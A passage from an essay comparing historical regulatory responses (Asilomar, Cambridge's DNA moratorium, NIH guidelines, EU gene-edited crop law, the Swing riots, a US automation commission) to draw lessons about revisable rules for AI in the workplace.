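These episodes are famous partly because they make good stories, and duller ones might suggest different lessons. For example, when American supermarkets began to install scanners, Michigan passed a law in 1976 that required a price tag on almost every item. The state kept the law until 2011, and few people now cite it as a triumph or a disaster of early regulation.

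These cases also lack a comparison like the one Caprettini and Voth made between parishes with threshing machines and thousands without them. Nobody knows what would have happened in the 1970s without Asilomar. The experiments might have been just as safe, in which case the guidelines mainly delayed research, or a frightened Congress might have passed a much harsher law. For modified crops in Europe, the closest comparison is the United States, where people have eaten modified food for 30 years without evidence that it harms their health. But the two places also differed in their farms, their trust in regulators and their experience of mad cow disease.

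The most important difference between these cases and AI at work is what people stood to lose. Berg and his colleagues could work on something else for seven months and then return to their experiments, and European shoppers could refuse modified food without losing much. A warehouse picker can't set a livelihood aside in the same way. If an experiment with mice shows that a bacterium is harmless, most of the people who feared it will relax, but a trial showing that a robot picks perfectly gives the picker more reason to fear losing the job.

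The Swing riots may therefore be a better guide than Asilomar to how workers react, even though they came late. Unrest was lower where laborers had other jobs within reach. The automation commission similarly said that the best way to help people adjust was to assure them of a job or an income. A nearby factory might have calmed a thresher in a remote Wiltshire village in a way that safety evidence would not have.

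### Decisions that someone could revise

With those cautions, the cases do differ in one way that seems to matter: how hard it was to change the first decision.

| First decision | Who could change it | Time until they relaxed it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' pause on some DNA experiments, July 1974 | The scientists, at a meeting they had already called for | 7 months |
| Cambridge's moratorium, July 1976 | The city council | 7 months |
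| Federal guidelines on recombinant DNA, June 1976 | NIH, without a new law | 30 months |
| European law that came to cover gene-edited plants, 2001 | Parliament and national governments | 25 years |

The two shortest measures were temporary, and while they lasted, the scientists had to prepare for a meeting and the Cambridge board had to write a recommendation. Without these tasks, an expiry date might have achieved much less, because the councilors could have waited three months and then voted based on the same fears. In Europe, legislators never had to justify the rules, because the expiry dates applied to permits for individual crops. Companies had to justify their products again every ten years to keep those permits.

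NIH's guidelines had no expiry date, but the agency had experts who followed the evidence, and it could rewrite the guidelines. The EU's food safety agency, founded in 2002, also had experts. It assessed many crops and often found no safety problem, but it could only advise. Good information changed the American rules because the people who received it had the power to act on it. The EU AI Act's computing threshold is closer to the American model because it can be adjusted.

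The criteria in the rules also mattered. NIH sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed, so it could move a type of experiment to a lower level once tests showed that it was safe. The European law classified plants by breeding method, so evidence about a plant could not change its classification.

When rules are easy to loosen, officials may drop something useful, as California's DMV arguably did when it stopped collecting reports of every takeover in a driverless truck. The NIH guidelines had two other weaknesses, because NIH was paying for the research it regulated and the guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money. Cambridge dealt with both better, because its ordinance covered research regardless of who paid for it and residents had a part in the decision. In 1978 the federal government also put more people from outside science on NIH's advisory committee.

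The automation commission, which Congress had given a year, left behind no rule that could go out of date, but also no one to keep watch. Its members suggested a permanent body of private citizens to follow social change and set out the alternatives. Philip Sporn, an electric power executive on the commission, called the idea "the denial of the essence of a free society". The country never got a lasting body of that kind. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but the office had to cover all technologies, and Congress closed it in 1995.

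The commission surveyed the 36 largest American industries and judged 16 of them unlikely to automate at all within ten years. If someone had been responsible for repeating the survey in 1971 and 1976, the government could have seen where the forecast was failing while factory workers still had time to retrain.
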